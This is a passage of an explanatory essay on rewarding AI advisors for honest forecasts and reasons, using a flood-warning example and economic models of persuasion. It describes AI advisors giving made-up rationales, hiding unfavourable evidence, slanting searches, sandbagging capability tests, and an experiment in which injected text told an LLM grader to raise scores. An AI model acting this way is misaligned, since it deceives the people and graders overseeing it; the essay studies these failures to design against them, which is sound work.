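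Trainers already use proper scoring rules to reward models for their own forecasts. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses them to score the confidence a model states with its answer, which the usual reward of 1 or 0 ignores. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents with a proper score plus a bonus for valid formatting, and separates an agent's failure to find relevant information from its failure to turn good information into a good probability. With a reward based on the listener's forecast, an advisor can also fall short by knowing the right probability but failing to convey it.

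Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that these rules can give a model different signals when it learns from a limited number of examples.

None of this rewards the advisor for giving its reasons yet. An official who trusts the advisor will change their forecast to 70% when it says only "70%", and the advisor will get the same reward as if it had explained itself.

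### Two gates and two useless forecasts

Sometimes a forecast without reasons contains no information. Suppose a low road runs between a river gate and a sea gate. If both gates are open, the water runs through. If both are shut, no water gets in. If only one is open, water comes in and can't get out, so the road floods. Each gate is equally likely to be open or shut, independently of the other.

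One advisor knows the position of the river gate and another knows the position of the sea gate. Each correctly forecasts a 50% chance that the road will flood, because the outcome depends entirely on the gate it can't see. However many times the advisors exchange forecasts, they stay at 50%, and so does an official who hears both. But if one says "the river gate is open" and the other says "the sea gate is shut", the official knows that the road will flood.

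*Tell Me Why* cites a result that people can pool everything they know by exchanging forecasts if their pieces of information are independent once the outcome is fixed. The gates don't meet this condition, because if the road floods and the river gate is open, the sea gate must be shut.

The gates also expose a flaw in paying for each change in the forecast. The first advisor to reveal its gate leaves the official at 50% and earns nothing. The second moves the official to 100% and earns 0.69. Their information was equally necessary, and if they had spoken in the opposite order, the payments would have been reversed. If explaining costs anything, the first advisor loses by speaking, and each would rather wait for the other. (The next section deals with advisors that delay or slant what they say.)

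A fairer method, the Shapley value, averages what each advisor adds over every possible speaking order. Each advisor here would add 0 in one order and 0.69 in the other, so each gets 0.35.

Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing what the official would have forecast after every possible combination of reports. There are four combinations with two advisors, counting no reports at all, and 1,024 with ten. An official can't forget a report after reading it, so the town would need a new official for each combination, or a language model standing in for the official. Advisors can also exploit the split by using more than one name. If two advisors know the same fact, each gets half the payment for it, but if one of them submits it under two names, that advisor gets two thirds.

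### A mechanism that pays for reasons

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger, Bakker and Chen start from the more common problem that experts often draw on the same sources. Suppose the official starts at 50% and two advisors each forecast an 80% chance of a flood. If their evidence is separate, the official should move to 94%. If both have read the same weather bulletin and nothing else, the official should move only to 80%, because going further would count the bulletin twice. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but if the advisors also give their reasons, the official can see whether both relied on the bulletin.

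The paper treats each expert's evidence as a collection of pieces, some of which other experts also have. It measures evidence in log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces add up. On this scale, 0 is a 50% chance, 1 is 73% and 2 is 88%. The overlap, ρ, is the share of evidence that any two experts have in common.

Suppose there are three experts, the overlap is 0.5, and each expert's evidence has an average strength of 1. A listener who hears only forecasts can't tell which parts are repeats, so they have to discount every forecast. The right weight for each is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.5, which gives a total strength of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A listener who hears the reasons can count each piece of evidence once. The first expert adds 1, the second adds 0.5 of new evidence, and the third adds 0.25, for a total of 1.75. If the evidence points towards a flood, the official would put its probability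 at about 82% after hearing only forecasts and about 85% after hearing the reasons.

The figure of a quarter for the third expert also assumes that α = 1. The parameter α ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how quickly the new information from each later expert shrinks, with 1 being the fastest rate. Near α = 0, all the experts share any information that two of them share, so each expert after the first adds a new half.

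| Experts heard | Forecasts only | With reasons, α = 1 | With reasons, α near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 5.50 |

With α = 1, both columns approach 2 as the number of experts grows, so the main advantage of reasons is that the official needs fewer experts to get close to that limit. With α near 0, ten experts' reasons are worth three times as much as their forecasts. Reasons add nothing if the experts' information doesn't overlap, because the official can add up their forecasts, or if it overlaps completely, because one forecast is enough.

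The payment scheme involves a principal, who wants a good forecast, and a supervisor, who reads the experts' reports. In the flood example, the river authority could be the principal, the official could be the supervisor, and several AI advisors could be the experts.

1. The advisors report one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and the official's forecasts so far.
2. Each advisor sends a forecast and decides whether to go to the trouble of writing a rationale.
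3. After each report, the official sends an updated forecast to the authority.
4. Once the outcome is known, the authority pays the official the logarithmic score of every forecast, minus the score of the starting forecast. It pays each advisor for the change that its report made to the official's score.

The official does best by reporting honestly, because the score is proper. But the advisors have no reason to give their reasoning. An official with no private information copies the latest forecast, since each advisor has already taken the earlier reports into account. A rationale wouldn't change what the official reports, so an advisor would earn nothing for the effort of writing one.

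The proposed solution is for the official to promise in advance to ignore any report without a rationale. A bare forecast then earns 0, so the authority only has to pay more for an explained forecast, on average, than the explanation costs. If a rationale costs $5 to write and the expected improvement is 0.08, as in the move from 50% to 70%, the authority must pay a little over $60 per point. The advisor then gains about $20 if the road floods and loses about $31 if it doesn't.

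Under these rules, honest forecasts with honest rationales are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to behave differently. The incentive is weaker for rationales than for forecasts, because an advisor loses money by misreporting its forecast but earns the same from a false rationale that supports the same forecast. The flood advisor that relied on the length of the official's message could write about soaked ground instead and still collect its full payment.

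The researchers suggest also paying each advisor a share of the official's later scores. An advisor that gave a false rationale would lose some of that share, because later advisors would find it harder to tell what was new. The payment would also help in the gate example, because the first advisor would earn something when the second supplied the missing information. But it only works if other advisors report later, so the last one could still make up its reasons.

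### Where the assumptions fail

The mathematics assumes that everyone starts from the same probability and knows that the others do too, which is probably not true of a hydrologist and a town official. They also need to know how much the advisors' sources overlap. An official who assumed an overlap of 0.5 among three advisors with completely separate sources would use only half of the advisors' evidence.

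It also assumes that the official updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Real people are swayed by good writing and stubborn about bad news. The payment gives some protection against an advisor that is too persuasive, because the advisor loses money if it pushes the official past the right number. But the payment rewards exaggeration when the official is sceptical. Suppose the official always moves halfway from 50% to whatever the advisor says. An advisor that believes 70% then earns the most by falsely saying 90%, because that moves the official to 70%.

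Promising to ignore unexplained reports can make the official's forecast worse. Suppose an advisor has good grounds for a 95% forecast but no time to write them down. By staying at 50%, the official gives up 0.49 points on average, six times what the advisor in the earlier example earned for a move to 70%. Once the report has arrived, the official would do better to break the promise, but an advisor that expects this will stop explaining, so somebody has to enforce the rule. The rule also does the most harm when knowledge has no short justification, such as AlphaGo's sense of a position.

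An AI trainer can avoid most of this problem. During training, a program can give zero reward to any answer without a rationale, which endangers nobody because the practice questions are about past storms. In real use, the official can still read a warning that comes without a rationale. The trainer must also decide what counts as a rationale, because an advisor could write "because of the weather" under every forecast. In the model, people can ignore a rationale that doesn't fit its forecast, but the model provides no method for judging rationales.

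A more basic limitation is that reasons have value in this model only when combined with other people's reasons. If there is only one advisor and the official knows nothing, the advisor's reasons add nothing to its answer. The official who knew about the blocked drain would benefit from them, because that official is in effect a second expert. But the scheme rewards improvement in tonight's forecast, so the advisor could earn its full reward even if the official learned nothing useful for next month.

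The gates don't fit the model at all. The model assumes that each piece of evidence helps predict the outcome on its own, but knowing the position of only one gate doesn't help. Under the basic payment, the advisor that has to speak first should therefore keep quiet.

*Tell Me Why* does not test any of this on people or AI systems, and suggests experiments as a natural next step. The year before, researchers had tried rewarding a language model based on a reader's forecast, which is one part of the idea.

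### A model trained on its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, wanted a model to write paragraphs that gave readers the right amount of confidence. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text go on to make calibrated forecasts, in which, for example, things given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

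They started with Llama 2 7B, a small language model released in 2023. It wrote many paragraphs in answer to the same request, and a stronger model summarised them into one, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the summary might say that the model was 90% sure. Band and colleagues trained Llama to write like these summaries, then moved on to reinforcement learning:

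1. They took a trivia question with a known answer and turned it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model wrote the paragraph.
3. A reader looked at the paragraph and the question, and gave a probability to each possible answer.
4. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

A paragraph that leaves the reader 60% sure of the correct answer gets a reward of −0.51. One that leaves the reader 99% sure of an answer gets −0.01 if that answer is right, but −4.6 if it is wrong and the reader gives the correct answer only a 1% chance. The reward depends on the reader's final forecast rather than the improvement, but this makes little difference in training. Subtracting the reader's starting score, which is negative, would raise the reward of every attempt at a question by the same amount, so the attempts would rank in the same order.

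Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained two models to simulate a reader. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph and the other gave each a probability. A further penalty kept Llama close to its earlier style to limit how far it could exploit the simulated reader's mistakes.

The trained model left both human and simulated readers much better calibrated than a version rewarded for correct facts did, with similar or better accuracy. With simulated readers, the improvement also carried over to science and biomedical questions, and to writing biographies, which the model had not been trained to do. This is good evidence that training with a simulated reader can produce text that also helps human readers.

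The evidence that this reward produces reasons is much weaker. In a sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model wrote that it had "75% confidence" that Byrne had worked for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, but it gave no grounds for this. The theory in *Tell Me Why* predicts this result, because a reader can copy the number without the model having to explain it.

The researchers also told readers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. That made sense for testing how reliable the text itself was, but it removed the main benefit of reasons, which is that readers can combine them with their own knowledge. A designer who wants reasons should instead give the simulated reader some facts that the advisor doesn't have. If the reader knows about the blocked drain, "40 millimetres of rain" becomes more useful than "20% chance of flooding".

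An advisor can also be accurate by making vague claims, from which a listener may learn little. In the biographies, even the model that had gone through only the first stage of training was more accurate than the one rewarded for facts. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first-stage model making more claims that were correct but less precise.

### Scoring the reasons themselves

A trainer can reward a rationale for matching a trusted account of the same case, rather than for improving the listener's forecast. After a flood, for example, hydrologists might report that the ground was saturated and the mill gate had jammed. An advisor that had named the jammed gate the night before the flood would score well.

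In *ElicitationGPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) built a method of this kind for university courses where students review each other's homework. The instructor reviews some of the same homework, and the method scores each student's review against the instructor's.

1. A language model reads all the instructor's reviews for an assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct.
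2. It marks where each of the instructor's reviews stands on each point, which shows how common each fault is.
3. It marks the student's review in the same way, including the points on which the student said nothing.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the two sets of marks.

The rule gives more for noticing something unusual. Suppose 20% of the homework has a faulty first step.

| What the student's review says | First step is faulty | First step is fine |
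|---|---|---|
| It is faulty | 1 | 0.375 |
| It is fine | 0 | 0.625 |
| Nothing, or "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework and always writes "fine" averages 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. One who always writes "faulty" also averages 0.5, and so does one who writes nothing. Reading the homework and getting it right averages 0.7. (The paper's formula for this rule has the scores for the two kinds of mistake the wrong way round. As printed, it would reward students for guessing "fine".)

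Wu and Hartline prove that a writer who hasn't read the homework can't expect to score higher than by answering "I don't know", even with text designed to trick the language model. The model turns any text into some fixed set of marks, and a proper scoring rule gives blind guesses no advantage. The proof doesn't cover writers who have read the homework and know how the model misreads text, as an AI advisor might after long training.

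Asking a language model directly for a score is simpler but much less safe. The researchers ended each review with a paragraph telling the model to score it slightly higher. They had warned the model that reviews might contain such tricks, but scores still rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The point-by-point method agreed fairly well with human grading. In three classes of 12 to 24 students, the most consistent version's ranking of students correlated at 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's scores for their reviews. Its ranking also correlated at 0.59 to 0.65 with the students' overall course grades, while the instructor's review scores correlated with those grades at 0.47 to 0.55. The true figures for the method may well be lower, because this was the best of four versions and the classes were small.

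The original method gives no special weight to the points that an instructor cares about most. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores for each point to match the instructor's scores as closely as possible while keeping the rule proper. Their rule gave more weight to whether an algorithm was correct than to whether the homework was well organised. Its scores for individual reviews had a correlation of 0.717 with the instructor's, compared with 0.294 for the simple average of the original scores. The improvement may be partly overfitting, because the rule has six adjustable numbers for every point and each assignment has only about 23 reviews.

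Both methods assume that a writer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing about it. This is reasonable for a student checking a proof, who either has or hasn't found a mistake. It suits the flood advisor less well, because often the most anyone can honestly say is that the gate has probably jammed.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared ways of scoring peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They rewrote texts in ways that added no information, for example by rephrasing them, adding empty sentences or making every claim more extreme. Language models used as judges agreed best with human ratings, but they gave the rewritten texts higher scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the model.

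The researchers' new method broke the trusted account into single statements and asked a language model whether the text supported each one. It then subtracted the text's support for statements from an unrelated case. "Heavy rain can cause flooding" supports accounts of every flood in the county, so it scores almost nothing, while "the mill gate has jammed" supports only one. In 30 tests, no trick raised this method's scores significantly. Twenty of the tricks had worked on the same Claude model when it was used as a judge, so the resistance came from the method.

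The new method agreed less well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.47 on four datasets, against 0.26 to 0.63 for GPT-5-mini as a judge. Its perfect record against tricks may also be partly due to noise, because a method passed a test whenever the researchers found no significant increase in scores, and random variation makes increases harder to detect. To check for this, they damaged texts, for instance by deleting every other sentence, and tested whether scores fell. The new method failed to detect the damage in only 3 of 37 tests. A similar method that compared whole texts failed in 15, so the perfect record it also had against tricks is much weaker evidence that it resists them.

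These were fixed tricks that the researchers had thought of in advance. A model in training tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever works. Xu and colleagues recommend testing against an opponent that searches for weaknesses in this way.

### When nobody will learn the answer

If the town opens an emergency gate and the road stays dry, nobody will know whether it would have flooded otherwise. *Tell Me Why* outlines a version of its scheme for such questions. Advisors report in turn as before, but the process has a small, fixed chance of ending after each report. When it ends, the official's last forecast is used in place of the true answer, and each advisor's payment depends on how far it moved the official towards that forecast.

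Suppose the last forecast is 85%. The authority could pay an earlier advisor that moved the official's forecast from 50% to 70% as if the road had flooded with probability 0.85. The advisor would earn 0.85 × 0.34 − 0.15 × 0.51 = 0.21. If the process has a 5% chance of stopping after each report, it averages 20 reports, so most advisors can expect later ones to correct their mistakes. An advisor that misleads the official therefore can't count on the error lasting until the final forecast.

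In a similar variant of text scoring, Xu and colleagues used another person's independent review of the same work for some datasets that had no trusted account. A town could score one advisor's rationale by how much better it supports what a second advisor wrote about the same road than what the second advisor wrote about a different road.

Both variants depend on the other advisors having information of their own. Twenty copies of the same AI model would probably make the same mistake about the gate, agree with each other and all collect their payments. The town would do better to use advisors built on different data. It could also include some roads where the answer will be known by noon, base payment for those on the real result, and not tell the advisors which roads these are.

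## Advisors who withhold or slant their reasons

The payments in the last section work only if the advisor cares about them more than anything else. But a company that sells flood barriers might build an advisor that recommends barriers too often, or training might give an advisor a preference that nobody intended. Economists studied advisors with their own interests long before AI advisors existed. How much such an advisor can mislead people depends mostly on what those people can check.

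### When the listener can't check anything

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an advisor can tell a listener whose goals differ slightly from the advisor's. Economists call such advice cheap talk because sending a message carries no penalty in itself and the listener can't verify it.

Suppose the river will peak between 0 and 100 centimetres above its bank, with every level equally likely. The advisor knows the level, and the official chooses the height of a temporary wall. The official wants the wall exactly as high as the water. The advisor wants it 5 centimetres higher, a bias of 1/20 of the full range. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the wall's height and the height they wanted.

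If the official believed any number the advisor gave, the advisor would add 5 to the true level. If the official subtracted 5 to allow for this, the advisor would add 10, and they would never settle. Vague statements can still work. The advisor says which of a few ranges the level falls in, and the official builds to the middle of that range. For the advisor to have no reason to lie, it must be equally happy with either wall when the level is exactly on a boundary. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the condition for this case:

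next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4 × bias

This makes each range 20 centimetres wider than the one below. If there are three ranges and the lowest is x centimetres wide, then x + (x + 20) + (x + 40) = 100. The lowest is therefore 13.3 centimetres wide, and the boundaries lie 2/15 and 7/15 of the way up the full 100 centimetres. With four ranges, the lowest would have to be −5 centimetres wide, so the advisor can send at most three different messages.

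| Advisor says | True level | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 13.3 cm | 6.7 cm |
| "Middle" | 13.3 to 46.7 cm | 30 cm |
| "High" | 46.7 to 100 cm | 73.3 cm |

At a level of 46.7, for example, the advisor wants a wall of 51.7, which is halfway between 30 and 73.3.

The official's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 12.6 centimetres with this advice and 28.9 without it. If the official let the advisor choose the wall's height, the error would always be 5 centimetres. Wolitzky gives a slightly better rule that lets the advisor choose any height up to a limit, here 95 centimetres. So when the bias is small, the official does better by handing over the decision than by listening and then deciding. This works only if the official cannot change the wall afterwards. Otherwise, they would take 5 centimetres off, and the advisor would start to exaggerate again.

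The larger the bias, the less the advisor can convey. With a bias of 25 centimetres or more, the advisor can't convey anything, and it can convey ten different messages only if the bias is less than 0.6 centimetres. Even with a small bias, there is always an equilibrium in which the official ignores the advisor and the advisor therefore has no reason to say anything useful.

A rationale that nobody can check is also cheap talk, however long it is, though talking for longer can help a little. In one of Wolitzky's examples, where the advisor has a bias of 10 centimetres, the advisor speaks once, and a random draw then determines whether it may say more. This lowers the official's typical error from 17.6 to 17.3 centimetres.

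### When the advisor can hide evidence but not fake it

The result changes when advisors give evidence that can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces research on this case to 1981 work by Grossman and by Milgrom, in which advisors can withhold information but can't lie.

Suppose the advisor has a photograph of an upstream gauge that shows how high the river will rise. It can show or withhold the photograph but can't alter it. This time it wants the highest wall it can get. An official who hears nothing might first guess 50 centimetres. But an advisor with a photograph showing more than 50 would have shown it, so silence means less than 50, and the official should guess 25. Then an advisor with anything above 25 would show it too, and by the same argument the guess falls to 12.5 and eventually to 0. The advisor therefore shows every photograph, because the official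 would take a missing one to mean a rise of 0.

The argument fails if the official isn't sure that the photograph exists. If there is only a 50% chance that the advisor has one, the advisor hides any photograph that shows less than 41 centimetres, and an official who hears nothing builds a 41-centimetre wall. That is the average level when the advisor says nothing, since some silent advisors have no photograph and others are hiding a low one. If the river is going to rise only 5 centimetres, the wall is about eight times as high as it needs to be.

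The argument also fails if the official doesn't know which way the advisor leans, or doesn't notice that anything is missing. Missing evidence is easy to overlook in written reasons, because an advisor that has read 300 gauge readings and quotes three doesn't seem to be withholding anything. The trainer can log everything the advisor looks up and give the log to the official, or to a program that compares it with the rationale, so that the official knows what the advisor could have shown.

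### Choosing what to find out

Even an advisor that reports everything it finds can slant the result by choosing where to look. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor and a judge who both initially think a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of the truth and chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must by law report the full outcome.

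A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

| Per 100 defendants | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the judge correctly calculates a 50% chance of guilt and convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, half of them of innocent people. The prosecutor never lies, and the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, which is no better than acquitting everyone without a trial.

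Rewarding improvement in the judge's forecast, as in the last section, would discourage this. With the logarithmic score, the slanted investigation earns the prosecutor 0.19 per case on average and a perfect one earns 0.61. The prosecutor would still prefer the slanted one if each conviction were worth more than about 1.4 points. A trainer who doesn't know how much an advisor wants a particular outcome can't be sure the reward is large enough.

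An AI advisor that decides which records to search is like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who chooses what to investigate. If the advisor can also search again and leave out unfavorable results, it has more power than the prosecutor, who in the model can't conceal a known result. The prosecutor's evidence there either proves the defendant innocent or is just strong enough to convict. So if an official closes roads when the risk reaches 50%, and the advisor's evidence for closing them repeatedly puts the risk at 50% or 51%, the official should ask what else the advisor could have looked up.

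### Stories that fit the facts

An advisor can also mislead people by slanting the interpretation of facts they already know. In a 2021 model by the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam, the listener adopts whichever explanation makes the known facts most likely.

Suppose a road flooded in each of the first three storms of the year and stayed dry in each of the next three. An official with no earlier knowledge of the road, who thinks nothing has changed, should forecast a 50% chance of flooding in the next storm. An advisor points out that a crew cleared the culvert after the third storm and says that only the storms since then count, which lowers the forecast to 20%. The advisor's explanation also fits the record nearly nine times as well, because this pattern of storms has a probability of 1/16 if the flood rate changed after the third storm and 1/140 if it didn't.

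The crew did clear the culvert, but that may have made no difference. Six storms can produce 64 different records of floods and dry nights. In 56 of them, a story in which everything changed on some date fits better than one in which nothing changed. Something will have happened in the town around most dates, so the advisor can usually find an event to explain the change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a listener who also hears the true story is easiest to mislead when the true story fits the facts poorly.

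The official can guard against this by testing the advisor's explanation on facts the advisor hadn't seen when it gave the explanation. If clearing culverts matters, other roads should have stayed dry after crews cleared their culverts. A trainer can do the same by rewarding an explanation only for how well it predicts the effects of storms that the trainer kept from the advisor.

### Waiting for someone else to speak

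Under a market scoring rule, the order in which advisors speak also affects their rewards. The two advisors that each knew the position of one gate would both rather speak second, so they wait. If two advisors have instead read the same bulletin, and it justifies moving the official from 50% to 80%, the first to speak earns 0.19 on average and the second earns nothing, so both hurry to speak first.

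Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner showed in 2016 that this pattern holds much more generally for traders in prediction markets. Traders reveal what they know at once if their information consists of substitutes, and as late as possible if it consists of complements. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, define substitutes roughly as information that reduces a forecast's error less if the forecaster already has the other person's information. Complements reduce the error more in that case.

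Advisors that wait for each other can give good advice too late to be useful, such as at seven o'clock when the official has to close the road by six. To prevent this, the town can make all the advisors submit their reasons at the same time and split the payment by Shapley value, so that the two gate-watchers share it equally. A lone advisor has no reason to wait, because its payments for several small changes add up to the payment for one large change.

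### Several advisors with different interests

The town could also use several biased advisors, hoping they will expose each other. In the wall example, it might add an advisor that wants the wall 5 centimetres too low. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that this helps, and that advisors with small, opposite biases are good to consult. But if the advisors might misread the level slightly, they still report only ranges.

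In theory, the official could get exact reports by threatening that if the advisors disagree, he will build a wall they both hate. Wolitzky warns that this doesn't look robust, and one misread gauge could trigger the threat. A more practical idea, which Wolitzky credits to Battaglini, works when the decision has more than one part. The official asks each advisor only about the part in which it has no stake. If one contractor gains from a higher wall and another from a longer one, the official asks the first about length and the second about height.

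Collina and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose one advisor belongs to a company that makes barriers and another to one that makes pumps. Each advisor's satisfaction equals the town's benefit, plus 0.3 if the town buys its company's product. Neither advisor's interests match the town's exactly, but their average satisfaction is the town's benefit plus 0.15, whichever product the town buys. Because that bonus is constant, it doesn't affect which choice is best.

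The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' aims matches the listener's, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε, so the listener's aims lie close to the convex hull of the advisors' aims. If a perfectly aligned advisor could also lead the listener to the best action, then in every equilibrium the listener does at most 2ε worse than with that advisor.

To see why, suppose ε is 0 and the town is doing worse than it would with full honesty. If either advisor switched to full honesty, the official would make the best choice, without needing to know the weights. In equilibrium neither advisor wants to switch, so full honesty must be no better than the present situation for the barrier company's advisor or the pump company's, and therefore no better for their average. But their average is the town's benefit plus a constant, so full honesty can't be better for the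 town either, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The condition protects the town less than it seems to when the town might buy nothing. The average bonus is then 0.15 for buying either product and 0 for buying neither, so ε is 0.075 and the town could lose up to 0.15. With ten companies selling ten different products, the average bonus and the possible loss both fall to 0.03. But if all ten gain 0.3 from any sale, adding companies doesn't reduce the possible loss. AI advisors could easily share such an interest, for example if every trainer benefits when people use advisors more.

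The proof also assumes that each advisor fixes how it will answer in advance, as a company does when it releases a finished model, and that the listener knows how each one will answer. Unlike the two gate-watchers, all the advisors have the same information, so any of them could reveal everything. Collina and colleagues prove the same 2ε guarantee for a listener who evaluates all the advisors and then uses only the best one. A town could realistically do that, and the result no longer depends on whether an aligned advisor could lead the listener to the best action.

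To test whether the condition is plausible, the researchers had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under each of 100 reworded versions of one prompt. The best weighted average of the versions' ratings came substantially closer to the original prompt's ratings than any single version's did. They found the same with people's answers to opinion surveys. This supports the idea that a mixture of advisors can match a person's aims when no single advisor does, but the advisors in these tests had nothing to gain from misleading. The researchers also calculated equilibria for a simplified version of the game, and the listener always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

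Competition is less helpful against misleading stories. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, rival persuaders push each other towards stories that fit the past more closely. These stories make everything that happened look unsurprising, so the listener learns little from the facts.

### Getting an advisor to show what it can do

An advisor may also pretend to know less than it does. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat abilities as something an AI system can hide but not fake. A strong model can fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model can't pass by pretending to be strong.

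In the main example, the designer tests a model and then decides which actions to permit. The results depend on whether stronger models are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the designer can offer more freedom to models that pass harder tests. The designer then does as well as if the model's ability and bias were already known, because a strong model gains nothing by hiding its ability and a weak, biased one can't pass the harder tests.

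If stronger models are more biased, the designer wants to give them less freedom. But then a strong model can deliberately fail the test to get the freedom meant for a weak one. Testing becomes useless, and the designer can do no better than set the same limits for every model. Before relying on such tests, the designer needs evidence about how ability and bias are related, and a model's own test scores can't provide it.

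The same problem arises when a trainer rewards reasons. An advisor can always say that it has no explanation. If the trainer gives half marks for "I can't explain this" and none for an explanation with a small mistake, the advisor may learn to claim that it can't explain forecasts when it can. The trainer should make sure that showing real evidence always earns at least as much reward as claiming to have none.

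Bergemann and colleagues also use the fact that raising an AI system's reward need not cost money. If several AI agents hold different beliefs about one another, a designer could in theory get them to do anything they are capable of by scoring their reports about each other and making the rewards large enough. The researchers offer this as a benchmark and say that present systems may not have such sophisticated beliefs.

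### Speakers who want the listener to be right

Even when advisors have no conflict of interest, their reasons may not help people reject wrong answers. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, tested this with 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed funds earn more after fees than passive ones. Speakers recruited online answered each question and recorded an explanation. A speaker could win a $10 bonus if a listener then answered correctly, so speakers had no reason to mislead anyone, and the researchers told the listeners this.

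The 466 speakers left 6,910 usable recordings, with a median length of 26 seconds. Each listener first answered a question alone. The listener then saw a random speaker's choice, either with or without hearing the explanation, and could change their answer. Seeing only the choice raised the share of correct answers from 55.4% to 59.5%. Hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%.

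The whole benefit came from correct speakers.

| | Saw the choice only | Heard the explanation too |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong listener switched to a right answer | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Right listener switched to a wrong answer | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations helped correct answers spread but didn't help listeners resist wrong ones. Of the explanations that could have led listeners away from a right answer, only 4.7% contained a sound argument and 51.0% contained a fallacious one. Hearing the bad argument didn't make listeners any less likely to follow it. Such explanations would have helped the flood official accept right advice but not overrule wrong advice.

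In separate experiments, telling listeners the speaker's confidence as a number from 0 to 100 made almost no difference. Giving them a written transcript instead of the recording raised the rate of switching to right answers to 50.9%, so most of the recording's effect came from the words and the rest from the voice.

The researchers then found that the best predictor of an explanation's persuasiveness was its richness, meaning how detailed, well organised and specific it was. Explanations of right answers were much richer on average, and this accounted for about 60% of the difference between the effects on truths and on falsehoods. In a second version of the paper (2026), Graeber and colleagues report an experiment that changed only the richness of the language. Listeners followed the richer versions more often, even when independent readers judged the arguments to be identical.

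Among these speakers, richness was a useful clue because people who knew the answer usually had more to say. A language model can write a rich explanation of anything, so the clue may be worthless when the advisor is an AI. Graeber and colleagues note that the link between richness and truth may differ or even reverse when speakers have an incentive to persuade.

All the speakers had the same kind of bonus, so the results don't show whether paying for the listener's accuracy improved their explanations. *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, a registered trial plan, would come closer to testing this because it varies whether the adviser and the decision-maker have the same incentives and whether the adviser may explain the recommendation.

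Human advisors may also hold back from lying because they overrate the truth's power to persuade. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, find that people wrongly believe the truth is more persuasive than falsehood. This mistake wouldn't restrain an AI model that had tried thousands of messages in training, because training would have reinforced the ones that worked, whether or not they were true. Before relying on an advisor's reasons, a designer should therefore test how often listeners reject wrong answers whose explanations are as detailed and polished as those for the right ones.

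## Paying for what the learner can do afterwards

Rewarding an advisor for a better forecast tonight doesn't ensure that the official learns anything useful for next month. A trainer who wants the official to gain lasting knowledge can test them on something new after the advice ends and base the advisor's reward on the result.

### An exam as the measure of a good answer

*True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017) proposes judging an AI's answer by what the listener can do with it, because a true answer can still mislead. For example, an AI could truthfully report that a strategy will reduce cancer but leave out that the strategy works by killing everyone. Under the proposal, the AI briefs a person, the person sits an exam, and the AI earns its reward if the person answers correctly.

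One objection is that the AI will say whatever gets the official through the exam. If there are 20 questions, it can get the official to memorise 20 answers. The proposed solution is to ask one question, drawn at random from a list far too long to memorise. With 200 roads, 50 amounts of rain and 15 levels of groundwater, there are 150,000 possible questions, and an official who can answer any of them probably has a method. The AI must not know which question is coming, and can't speak to the official after the draw. Every question also appears on the list in its opposite form, so an official who always answers "no" would be right only half the time. To save time, officials can be examined without warning after only a small share of conversations.

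If the questions are too technical for the listener, a second AI rewords them. It must not know the answers, or it could hint at them.

One reader of the post also objected that most of what an AI has learned may not matter to people, so random questions could miss the important part. An exam on the cancer strategy might contain a million questions about proteins and one about survivors. The post's author agreed that this was a problem. Another reader suggested that the AI could teach a compressed table of answers without any understanding. The reply was that a person would still have to run the table in their head, and understanding helps with that. This is a fair reply for people, but it is weaker when the learner is a language model, which can keep thousands of words in view without forgetting any.

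In the original proposal, the exam questions are about the AI's own updated beliefs. A person could therefore pass just by agreeing with the AI, as with the grandmasters' chess puzzles. The town can avoid this by grading the answers against what the river actually did.

### Testing a model instead of a person

A student model is a language model that stands in for the human learner during training. The usual loop has four steps:

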